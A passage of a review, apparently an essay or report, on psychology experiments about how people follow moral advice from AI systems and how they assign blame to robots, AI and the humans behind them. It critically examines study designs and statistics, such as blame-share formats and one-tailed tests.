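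Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages. Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80% of participants identified the right one more than half the time. They may have recognized GPT-4's passages by their higher quality, but the passages were also somewhat longer, and 70% of participants mentioned length as a clue. Participants' average willingness to consult a chatbot for moral advice was only 2.38 on a five-point scale.

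Undergraduates are a fairly low standard of comparison. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a higher one, the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

People seem to agree less with a moral judgment when they suspect a machine wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guess whether a human or a language model wrote each one, and say whether they agreed with it. The guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate. Participants agreed less with judgments they believed were AI-generated, whatever the true source, although they had no overall preference for the human-written ones. *The Moral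 Turing Test* (2024) describes the same bias in an earlier study that used 60 scenarios and older GPT-3.5 models.

Participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so this result does not show that suspicion causes disagreement. Someone who dislikes a judgment may conclude that a machine made it. Garcia and colleagues found that participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, and suggest that participants may have expected such reasoning from an AI. This suggestion fits what Myers and Everett found about utilitarian advice.

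Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, chose at random which participants learned the source of the advice they read. The study used 20 dilemmas from the column The Ethicist, all published after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 was given a sample of the columnist's writing so that style would not reveal the author. Participants saw the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when the sources were hidden and 46.8% of the time when they were labeled, so labeling lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

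A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather receive advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. Because this group also answered a different question, the result doesn't show that reading the advice changed many people's minds. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that a person can find a machine's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human.

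### How far the advice changes judgments

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, directly measured the influence of AI moral advice in three UK studies. The studies used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

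In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Each participant saw either only selfish advice or only altruistic advice. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants read that their advisor was ChatGPT and the other half that it was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants then used a slider to mark what should be done, from -50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

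Selfish advice made participants' judgments about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did, and this effect did not differ significantly between advisors. Yet participants rated Shields's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 against 51.1 on a 100-point scale). They also rated him more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic.

"Equally persuasive" describes this result loosely. The estimated influence of the two advisors differed by about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11, so the true difference could be substantial. Other research makes rough equality more believable. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff tested twenty everyday dilemmas and again found AI advice as persuasive as human advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, participants tended to move toward the AI's advice, especially when it was not utilitarian, even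 though they trusted it less.

In their second study, Landes and colleagues gave some of the 490 participants a reason to distrust a particular machine. Participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, and answered some filler questions. They then had three exchanges with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either very useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. After two exchanges, participants rated the advice on a scale from -50 to 50. The average rating was 38 for the useful version and -33 for the useless one.

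Everyone then read sensible, pre-written advice about the original dilemma, either selfish or altruistic, and judged the dilemma again. The two kinds of advice pushed judgments about 24 points apart among people who had used the good version and 29 points apart among those who had used the bad version, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who had used the bad version still said they would be less willing to follow AdviceAI's advice, though it had just influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

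The 24-point effect probably overstates how much AI advice usually moves people. Landes and colleagues picked these two dilemmas because advice labelled as AI had swayed participants on them in the first study. The useless version's average quality rating also rose from -33 to about 1 after the sensible advice, so some participants may have decided that it was competent, at least on this question.

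Future military officers show a similar gap between what they say about AI advice and how they respond to it. *Robots in the moral loop* describes cadets who received advice from a robot or a human about a military dilemma. One wrote of the robot, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet about half the cadets moved toward the utilitarian option it recommended, much as they did with a human advisor. Most of those who had moved changed their answer again after a recommendation to protect civilians, which suggests that the first change was shallow.

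### Deferring and being convinced

A person can adopt an advisor's view by deferring or by being convinced. People defer when they accept a view because the advisor holds it, as most of us do when a physicist tells us that there are more than four phases of matter. Being convinced means weighing the advisor's reasons and finding them good, which is possible even when the advisor is unreliable. A person can also do both, as when a trusted friend makes a good argument.

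Many philosophers find deference much more troubling in ethics than in physics. Someone who believes only on a priest's word that eating meat is wrong may be right, but does not understand why and is poorly prepared for other moral questions. Some advocates of artificial moral advisors care more about results, and argue that deferring to a machine will lead to better decisions if its moral judgment is more reliable than its user's. Other advocates want to avoid deference altogether. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* discusses advisors that would question users and challenge their assumptions so that users reach their own conclusions.

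In their third study, Landes and colleagues tested which process was responsible. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice with one of three justifications. If reasons persuade people, advice with good reasons should influence them more than advice without any.

| Justification | What the laptop advice contained | Average change in judgment |
|---|---|---|
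| Good reasons | The extra $100 would be useful, and the uncle will probably understand | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | A bare recommendation, then a neutral restatement of the dilemma | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops may become sentient and resent a low price | 7 points more altruistic |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. The figure for good reasons is calculated from the published averages. Absurd reasons made people move away from the recommendation, although Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, checking that it "seems good enough" and then giving weight to the recommendation itself.

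Participants who received good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink their answer, even though their answers did not change significantly more. Participants generally denied that the advice had affected them and rejected the idea that an AI's recommendation is in itself a reason to change one's mind.

The evidence for deference is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Good reasons moved people about 3 points further than no reasons, with a margin of error of about 4 points, based on a rough calculation from the published statistics. Good reasons might therefore have added nothing, or as much as doubled the effect. The appeal of an extra $100 in the laptop dilemma is also obvious, so people who received a bare recommendation to take the money, followed by a reminder of both prices, could have thought of that reason themselves. They would then have changed their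 minds without deferring.

"Deference" is also an odd word for this, since the source made so little difference. People who defer to a physicist would normally stop if the physicist had just talked nonsense, but AdviceAI's earlier nonsense did not reduce its influence. Wolff's description of advice as a heuristic cue, a shortcut people use without much regard to who provides it, fits the results at least as well.

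Landes and colleagues describe a separate 2026 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl that supports the finding that reasons add little. Participants read one dilemma about sacrificing a person, with advice attributed to a human or an AI. Adding a short justification did not make the advice more persuasive.

But reasons did matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), which adapts Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. The 165 participants in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas. All but a control group first heard someone else's answers, which went against common moral norms on 12 of the dilemmas. One group heard the answers from six actors on a video call, another from what seemed to be an AI with a synthetic voice, and a third from the same supposed AI, which added a sentence or two of ethical justification.

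Participants conformed nearly as much to the AI that gave reasons (a score of 1.23, where lower means more conformity) as to the human majority (1.12). They conformed significantly less to the AI that gave only answers (1.56) than to either of the others. Participants who faced the human majority wrote down a different answer from the one they had just spoken aloud in 56% of cases, compared with less than 3% in either AI group. One participant explained that a crowd might judge him, and asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed what people really thought.

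This inference needs caution because each condition had only about 40 people. It is also unclear from the paper why a lower score should mean more conformity, since the score measures distance from "predicted" answers derived from the control group, and the scripted answers were meant to oppose that group's answers. The main comparison leaves out the control group, so it does not show how far any source moved people from the answers they would otherwise have given.

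If the result holds, it may still be compatible with that of Landes and colleagues. Few people would be suspicious of an ordinary suggestion like selling a laptop for more money. But an AI that contradicts common moral norms without explanation may seem broken, and some of Venerina's participants did conclude that the AI was undertrained. A justification could remove that suspicion. If so, reasons matter most when a recommendation would otherwise fail the "good enough" check, but no experiment has yet varied both the reasons and how strange the recommendation is.

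### Does influence require a seeming mind?

Most of these experiments varied or recorded the apparent source of the advice but did not measure perceived mind. Myers and Everett, Meincke and colleagues, and Landes and colleagues in their first study told participants that advice came from a human or an AI, then asked about trust, usefulness or reliability. Garcia and colleagues recorded people's guesses about the source. AdviceAI's two versions differed in competence, which is related to perceived agency, but participants rated only its quality and trustworthiness. Aharoni's participants judged the authors' intelligence and compassion, but nearly all thought the authors were human.

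Dolan reports an experiment in which a chatbot discussed personal stress before giving moral advice. The experiment measured perceived moral agency and emotion, but its main outcome was trust, which the influence studies show is a poor guide to whether people change their minds.

The label studies still provide indirect evidence. If influence depended heavily on how much mind people see in an advisor, ChatGPT's advice should have influenced them much less than a philosopher's. No such gap was obvious, so advice can probably influence people without coming from something that seems to feel, at least when they read it once and answer immediately.

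Some perceived agency may still be necessary. Stone's participants rated ChatGPT above animals on thinking, so most people do not see a chatbot as mindless. A better test would present the same recommendation as the result of a random draw. If it shifted people's judgments just as much, the words alone would be enough, whereas a smaller shift would mean that the belief that something had thought about the problem was contributing. The useless version of AdviceAI is the closest existing approximation to this test, and it still influenced people, which suggests that they do not require much thought from a source.

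Giving reasons might also make a machine seem more like it has a mind. Venerina and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of their result, and their interviews offer some support. One participant who heard only answers called the AI "a soulless machine", while one who heard reasons said it had put forward arguments about moral norms that he agreed with. But the researchers used the interviews only as illustrations and had no measure of perceived mind with which to test the idea.

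Perceived mind may matter more for whether people ask an AI for moral advice than for whether they follow it. The cadet who complained that the robot "does not know moral correctness" was giving a reason not to consult it, and most of Meincke's participants preferred a human advisor before they had seen any advice. But people can receive moral guidance without seeking it. Aharoni and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a new car. The person has not asked a moral question, but the environmental impact of the cars the chatbot lists is a moral matter.

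## When do people blame the machine itself?

People usually assign blame after something has gone wrong, and doing so requires information they don't need when deciding whether to accept a machine or follow its advice: what it did, what it knew, and whether it could have acted differently. Malle reports in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines* that between half and three quarters of participants in his drone-strike experiments treated the machine as a proper target of blame, although many philosophers have assumed that people would not seriously ask these questions about a machine.

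### The path model of blame

Malle also helped to develop the path model of blame. In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe describe blame as the result of a series of questions. When someone notices that an event has violated a norm, they first ask whether an agent caused it. If a storm caused it, there is nobody to blame. If an agent caused it, they then ask whether the agent did so intentionally.

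When a violation is intentional, people consider the agent's reasons, because a good reason can justify the act, as when a paramedic breaks a car window to reach a trapped child. When it is unintentional, they ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. A driver whose brakes fail without warning had the duty but not the ability, and therefore deserves little blame.

Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, say the model treats these steps as necessary and sufficient for blame, and they study judgments that may be exceptions. The order of the steps is also disputed. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, contrast "blame-late" models, in which people infer what an agent was thinking before they blame it, with "blame-early" models, in which blame comes first. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*,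 argues that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other repeatedly as people imagine how events could have gone differently. If blame comes early, people may see intention in a robot because they already blame it.

### One accident, step by step

Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote short accident stories for the experiments in *Hazardous machinery*. In one, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt near an autonomous fabrication robot. The robot is moving a sharp metal rod along the production line, and the rod impales the worker's shoulder.

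The norm violation is clear, since people should not get hurt at work. The robot physically caused the injury, but in the model, people consider whether an agent caused it. Someone who sees the robot as an agent will ask about its intentions, while someone who sees it as equipment will look for a person instead, such as whoever let the worker make repairs with the line running.

Nothing in the story suggests that the robot meant to hurt anyone, so blame depends on duty (whether it should have stopped when a person came near) and capacity (whether it could detect people). If it had no suitable sensors, it could not have prevented the injury, and the blame should go to those who designed it or chose to use it near workers. If it could detect the worker but failed to stop, there is a case for blaming the robot.

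Suppose instead that the robot detected the worker but kept going to avoid delaying production. It would then have continued intentionally, and people would weigh its poor reason for doing so.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, point out that blaming a robot for an unintentional violation assumes that it could have acted differently, while blaming it for an intentional one assumes that it can weigh conflicting reasons and choose autonomously. These capacities are part of agency. The model does not require an agent to feel anything, so it implies that perceived experience should matter much less for blame than perceived agency.

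### Robots and humans in the same dilemma

In a moral dilemma the machine chooses what to do, so its reasons should matter. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots, in two online experiments with 316 participants. This line of research uses a story set in a coal mine, where a train with failed brakes is about to kill four miners. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one person.

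*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that participants found flipping the switch more permissible for the robot than for the human. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting.

The difference in permissibility did not hold up in later work. Malle's summary of several mine studies reports that people applied much the same norms to humans and robots, but still blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The robot's appearance may affect this gap. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes an experiment in which people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but blamed less humanlike machines more than a human for refusing the sacrifice.

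In one military dilemma, a drone strike would stop two suicide bombers but has an 80% chance of killing a child. Military lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. In two studies, participants blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, by 0.55 and 0.58 standard deviations. They showed no such difference when blaming an autonomous drone or an AI decision-maker.

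Malle explains both patterns by the justifications people can imagine. A pilot who launches the strike acts in line with superiors, and one who cancels it goes against them. People are less inclined to see a machine as part of a chain of command, and they mentioned the command structure less often when explaining how much they blamed a machine. In the mine, people can imagine how hard it would be to sacrifice someone, so they partly excuse a repairman who can't do it, but they find it harder to imagine a robot's reluctance.

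To test this, Malle added a passage saying that the robot "struggles with the difficult decision" and is running out of time. The extra blame for a robot that did nothing then fell from 0.60 standard deviations to 0.25. This fits the explanation, although the passage also makes the robot seem more humanlike in general. It suggests that seeing a mind in a machine can reduce blame as well as increase it, because people can then credit the machine with good reasons for what it did.

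The finding that people blame robots more than humans for failing to intervene has replicated fairly well with the mine story. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found this, but differences in method made the comparison difficult. Komatsu and colleagues therefore ran a closely matched experiment with 503 Japanese participants and a second one in Japan and the United States. People in both countries blamed robots more for inaction.

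Results from other designs are less consistent. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (PsyPost) describes an experiment in which participants blamed an AI more than a human for acting in the trolley dilemma, but blamed the two equally in the footbridge dilemma, a related problem about sacrificing one person to save several. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that agents who violated a norm received more blame than those who followed it, and that this effect was the same for humans and machines. So people do not generally blame machines more for inaction. When they do, it may be because the story makes human hesitation easy to excuse.

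### What people think the robot knows

Stuart and Kneer studied recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk of harm. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". In half the stories, Jarvis knew about the pollution. Many people fell ill if the season was dry, but nobody did if it was rainy.

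Blame depended mostly on what Jarvis knew. Knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors did not explain, while the type of agent explained about 4%. Participants attributed broadly similar knowledge to the human, the company and the robot, and rated their actions about equally wrong. They generally did not think any of the three wanted to pollute the water.

These results are weaker evidence for a perceived guilty mind than they appear. Participants read that "Jarvis knows this", so those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been repeating the story. They were not told what Jarvis wanted, so the ratings of desire are more informative, but these were low for everyone.

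Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean such attributions literally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls treating something as if it had beliefs and goals, in order to predict what it will do, the "intentional stance." A passenger who says that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes may only be taking this stance. If so, we would expect people to choose more cautious language when given the chance.

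Participants therefore rated four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. They favoured the cautious versions no more for the robot than for the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots. But participants could agree with all four statements and didn't have to choose the most accurate one. They had also just rated the plain statement that Jarvis knew, and may have wanted to be consistent.

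When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than the human or the company, and less than it did when nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer call this second result the "inverse outcome effect". It would be unusual, since *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that worse outcomes normally increase blame. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when real harm occurs, people play down the robot's guilt to keep looking for a responsible human.

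The evidence for this effect is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). In a companion experiment with a very similar story, the outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot.

### Does a more sophisticated machine get more blame?

That companion experiment, from Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, had 347 American participants and varied how sophisticated the robot was. In every version, Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway.

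| Version of Jarvis | Described abilities |
|---|---|
| Unsophisticated | Has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health |
| Semi-sophisticated | Also has those two concepts, uses language, and forms hypotheses about what people think |
| Sophisticated | Also has something like emotions, for example linking "distress" to a low battery |

Participants attributed more knowledge and more blame to the semi-sophisticated robot than to the unsophisticated one. Adding emotions made no further difference to either. The path model would predict this, since emotions do not help an agent foresee or prevent pollution.

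Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine when it has a "theory of mind", the ability to understand what others think and feel. But the semi-sophisticated robot had several abilities that the simplest one lacked. Participants may have blamed the simplest robot less only because they read that it had no concept of human health, so it could hardly have known it was endangering anyone. Testing a robot that understood pollution and illness but not other minds would separate the two explanations.

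Participants judged the use of the fertilizer equally wrong in all three versions, although they blamed the simplest robot less. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people usually give more weight to a human wrongdoer's mental state when judging wrongness than when judging blame. Some participants may have taken "wrong" to mean "mistaken", as when a calculator gives a wrong answer.

Dawtry and Callan changed only the label for the machine in their accident stories. Participants read eight stories, four about an "autonomous robot" and four about a "machine", drawn from 24 settings including surgery and cleaning. The stories gave no information about the machine's choices or inner states.

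In the first study, 145 participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher on agency than the machines and blamed them 0.29 points more, on seven-point scales. A second study with 143 people found similar differences. Ratings of experience were close to the minimum for both robots and machines. The differences are small. Also, one of the three blame items was about whether the robot or machine had caused the accident, which people can believe without blaming it.

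In a third study, 282 people read about an armed military robot with either more or less advanced abilities, such as recognizing objects and operating with little supervision. They rated its agency before reading about a raid in which it fired its machine gun and a civilian girl died, so anger about the death could not have raised those ratings. Participants blamed the more advanced robot more (3.53 out of 7, compared with 2.95). They blamed the commanding officer far more than either robot, with an average of about 5 in each version.

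### Does the wording produce the blame?

A sceptic could argue that these experiments create the attitude they are meant to measure. In the stories, the robot in the mine "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, and Jarvis "knows" about the pollution. Researchers then ask how much blame the robot deserves without first asking whether a robot can deserve any. Participants who want to be helpful may pick a number even if they find the question odd.

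How a robot is described affects people's answers about it. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found that people attributed more moral knowledge to robots with an emotional backstory than to other robots. Malle concludes that people morally evaluate robots if the robots are described as having mental capacities.

Malle and his collaborators also asked participants to explain their blame ratings. Some rejected the machine as a target of blame, writing, for example, that it had no moral compass or that its programmers were to blame. The share who did so varied considerably.

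| Experiment | Machine in the story | Participants who rejected it as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strike | AI decision-maker | 27.5% |
| Drone strike | Autonomous drone with an AI on board | 48.6% |
| Mine dilemma, three earlier studies | Repair robot | 32.0% |
| Mine dilemma, Japan | Repair robot | 16.3% |

People were much more likely to reject the drone than the AI decision-maker, even though both machines faced the same drone-strike decision. These figures count only people who volunteered an objection, so the true level of doubt may be higher.

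But the sceptic's argument casts more doubt on how much people blame robots than on differences in blame. If the question alone prompted people to blame robots, it should have raised ratings for the unsophisticated Jarvis as much as for the others. Participants could also choose "no blame". Stuart and Kneer cite a study in which participants who blamed a robot explained their ratings as they would for a human, by referring to its thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. They gave their reasons after choosing a rating, though, so some may have been rationalizing. Dawtry and Callan also found a difference in blame using stories that described no mental states, although the word "autonomous" hints at them.

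Some evidence comes from studies that did not use written stories. Komatsu and colleagues cite research in which about two thirds of people held a robot morally accountable for a mild wrong during a social interaction. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) used online video of a robot admitting to wrongdoing and found that people may be willing to punish it.

In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants played a repeated game for money with a human, a robot or a computer, then answered questions about why they had received an unexpectedly small reward. Participants who saw more experience in the robot after the game held it more responsible, while those who saw more agency in it considered it less of a cause of the result. This is nearly the opposite of what the vignette studies suggest. The result is correlational and concerns lost money rather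 than an injury, but it is a reason not to assume that the findings on agency apply outside written stories.

How much people blame machines remains uncertain. When Dawtry and Callan asked about people as well as the military robot, the robot's average blame rating was below the midpoint of the scale, and some mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues assigned an AI no fault. People's blame for machines seems to depend on what the machines appear to know and be able to do, but a high rating on a question about a robot alone is weak evidence that people would hold it responsible in practice.

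### Is it a mistake to blame a robot?

People are generally willing to hold a machine morally responsible, contrary to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim that they "typically baulk" at the idea. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared a robot pilot with a human one in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants rated the action similarly wrong in both cases. They held the robot less responsible than the human, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States and 1.22 in Germany, but the robot's average responsibility rating across the three countries was still above the midpoint of the scale.

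Sparrow and others also claim that blaming a machine is inappropriate, whether or not people do it. We can say that a traffic jam is to blame for a late arrival, but we only mean that it caused the delay. On this view, we must be able to regard something as a moral agent to hold it blameworthy.

Stuart and Kneer explain how several theories of blame support the view that blaming a robot is a mistake. If blame is a judgment that someone has shown ill will, it is misplaced when the target has no will. Other theories treat blame as resentment or indignation, which seem out of place toward equipment. The philosopher Miranda Fricker holds that a central purpose of blame is to make wrongdoers feel sorry for what they did, but a robot presumably can't feel sorry. Surveys showing that people blame robots cannot refute these arguments, because many people can make the same mistake.

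Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may correctly see that a robot pursues goals, wrongly infer that it has beliefs and desires, and then blame it as they would anyone with those mental states. They also mention the possibility that some AI systems are partial moral agents, as children are.

People routinely blame companies in conversation and in court, and participants in the fertilizer experiment blamed the company about as much as the human. If having no feelings of its own were enough to make something an unsuitable target for blame, blaming companies would be a mistake too. A defender of Sparrow's view can answer that a company is made up of people who can feel guilt and change its policies, while a robot is not.

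The case for blaming machines is stronger if the purpose of blame is to change behavior. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, moral criticism often serves to correct the person who did wrong. Stuart and Kneer expect some AI systems to learn from feedback that includes blame. Such a system could improve without feeling remorse. But a neutral error report might correct it just as well, in which case the moral criticism would add nothing.

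## Does seeing a mind in an AI move blame onto it and off people?

In 2020, only 7 of Stanford Medical Center's more than 1,300 resident physicians made the priority list for Covid vaccines, although some administrators and remote workers did. The center's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Some protesting residents held signs that read "We don't trust them" and chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024) uses the episode in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* to ask whether an AI can draw blame away from the people who built or deployed it.

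The scapegoating hypothesis is that the more mind people see in an AI, the more they will blame it and the less they will blame the people and companies behind it. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues compare this to the way people excuse themselves after harming others. Soldiers say they were only following orders, while their officers say they did not pull the trigger. Such excuses can work because responsibility is "often a zero-sum game". As robots carry out more of the acts that directly cause harm, companies and governments could shift blame onto them in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies that attribute failures to their AI "agent".

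People could blame an AI without blaming anyone else less. A court can convict both the officer who gives a criminal order and the soldier who carries it out, and people may blame an employer more when an employee knowingly did wrong. Showing that blame moves from people to an AI therefore requires evidence that seeing a mind in the AI makes people blame the humans involved less, as well as evidence that it makes them blame the AI more.

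### Joo's three studies

In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, a photo assistant called Mia labels a man's Black friends as gorillas. In others, an AI shows violent videos to children or gives people of high status priority for vaccines. Participants rated the AI's agency (how far it could be aware of its surroundings, plan and make intentional decisions) and its experience (how far it could feel emotions and had a personality). They then divided responsibility among the programmers, who received 40% on average, the company (35%), the government (17%) and the AI (8%).

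People who saw more mind in the AI assigned it a larger share of the responsibility. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 points less for the company. The shares of the programmer and the government did not fall reliably.

One of the published results for the company is almost certainly a copying error. When Joo separated the two dimensions, each extra point of perceived experience went with 4.09 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with 0.97 for agency. The paper reports the same 4.09 for the company, with the same standard error and confidence interval, and describes it as higher responsibility. But the correlation table shows that people who saw more experience in the AI assigned the company less responsibility (-0.23). The shares must also total 100%, so if the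 AI and the company each gained 4 points, the programmer and the government would have to lose about 8 between them, and neither showed any such loss. The true figure for the company is probably negative.

Because the first study was correlational, Joo's other two studies randomly varied the description of the AI. In the second study, 163 people read one or two stories about an AI that ranked people for vaccines or censored news. Some read only what the AI did. Others also read that it was a tall 30-year-old called Tay who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog, and loves *Star Wars*. This biography raised ratings of the AI's mind from 2.31 to 3.03 out of 7. Participants rated each party's fault separately, so they could blame every party heavily.

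The third study went back to having participants divide 100% of the blame. Its 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanized version named the AI Tony and described it as "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, has "situational awareness" and can make intentional decisions. This story also specified the humans' roles: a company funded the AI, a programmer developed it, and a management team worked with the algorithm to decide which videos were safe.

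| Party | Study 2 rating, plain AI | Study 2 rating, humanized AI | Study 3 share, plain AI | Study 3 share, humanized AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |

In Study 2, humanizing the AI raised its fault rating without lowering anyone else's. The programmer's and company's ratings rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The 95% confidence interval for the company runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, which nearly rules out scapegoating in that study.

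The company's share of the blame fell in Study 3, but the evidence is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and so halve the p-value. The p-values for the AI (0.04) and the company (0.045) were just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With ordinary two-tailed tests, both would be about 0.09, above the threshold. A one-tailed test is particularly hard to justify for the company, because Joo predicted that someone would receive less blame but not who. The company also lost more (6.3 points) than the AI gained (4.4), and most of the difference went to a person, the programmer.

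### Why the question format matters

When shares of blame must total 100%, raising one party's share lowers another's. The same would happen if someone rated blame for an AI and a company separately, from 0 to 100, and we then converted the ratings into shares.

| Situation | AI rating | Company rating | AI share | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI seems mindless | 8 | 72 | 10% | 90% |
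| The AI seems to have a mind, and blame moves | 20 | 60 | 25% | 75% |
| The AI seems to have a mind, and blame is added | 24 | 72 | 25% | 75% |

In the second row, people blame the company less than before, while in the third they blame it just as much and blame the AI more. The shares of blame are identical in both rows, so measuring only shares would not distinguish the two situations.

The same thing happens in Joo's data. If we count the lowest rating in Study 2 as zero blame and convert the averages into shares, the AI's share rises from 9.2% to 12.4% when it is humanized, while the company's falls from 31.3% to 30.7%. Yet people rated the company as more at fault when the AI was humanized. Asking them to divide a fixed total of blame could have made this increase look like a decrease.

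Joo instead offers a psychological explanation, that separate ratings may have made it harder for participants to distinguish the parties' roles. This is possible, but the studies also used different stories, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Randomly assigning participants to one format or the other, with the same story, would show how much the format matters. Shares remain useful when one party's gain is necessarily another's loss, as when several people split a bill. But blame has no fixed total, so showing that a company gets less of it requires a drop in the company's separate rating.

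### What separate ratings show elsewhere

Earlier research found that people can blame an AI without blaming anyone else less. In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) used seven incidents from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version in which the violation occurred, and others read one in which it did not. Those who read about the violation judged the AI's part to be more wrong, but not the part played by the organisation, the programmer or the users. People who saw more mind in the AI also considered it more morally at fault and its behaviour more intentional.

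That result gives the scapegoating hypothesis some support, because we might expect a racist outcome to count against the organisation that used the AI as well. But it compares a violation with no violation, rather than an AI that seems to have a mind with one that doesn't. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that a moral violation had happened, and people who doubt that anything wrong took place have little reason to blame an organisation.

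In *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) ran three experiments with 613 Americans. The stories were about Lucy, who maintains machines at a car-parts factory, and George, an intelligent robot that learns from experience. In one version, George learns that he works faster without Lucy's interference and intentionally causes harm. In another, he malfunctions and causes harm by accident. The harm was Lucy's death in the first experiment, a cut to her finger in the second, and lost profit for the company in the third. Participants rated how much they blamed each party from 1 to 7.

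| Harm | AI, accident | AI, intentional | Company, accident | Company, intentional | Developers, accident | Developers, intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy dies | 2.93 | 4.35 | 5.52 | 5.33 | 5.94 | 6.13 |
| Lucy's finger is cut | 2.00 | 4.30 | 4.32 | 4.80 | 4.86 | 5.39 |
| The company loses profit | 2.37 | 3.57 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 4.56 | 5.46 |

In the two less serious cases, participants blamed the company and developers more when George meant to do harm. When Lucy died, George's intent did not significantly change how much they blamed either group. If blame moved from people to a robot that seemed to act on its own intentions, both groups should have received less blame when George meant to do harm. Participants blamed the developers most in every version, perhaps because they thought a robot that decides to attack a worker is worse engineering than one that breaks down.

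Sullivan and Fosso Wamba also checked whether people who saw more mind in George blamed the humans less. They found little or no relationship, with correlations no stronger than -0.16. They conclude that blaming one party more "doesn't guarantee less blame to another agent".

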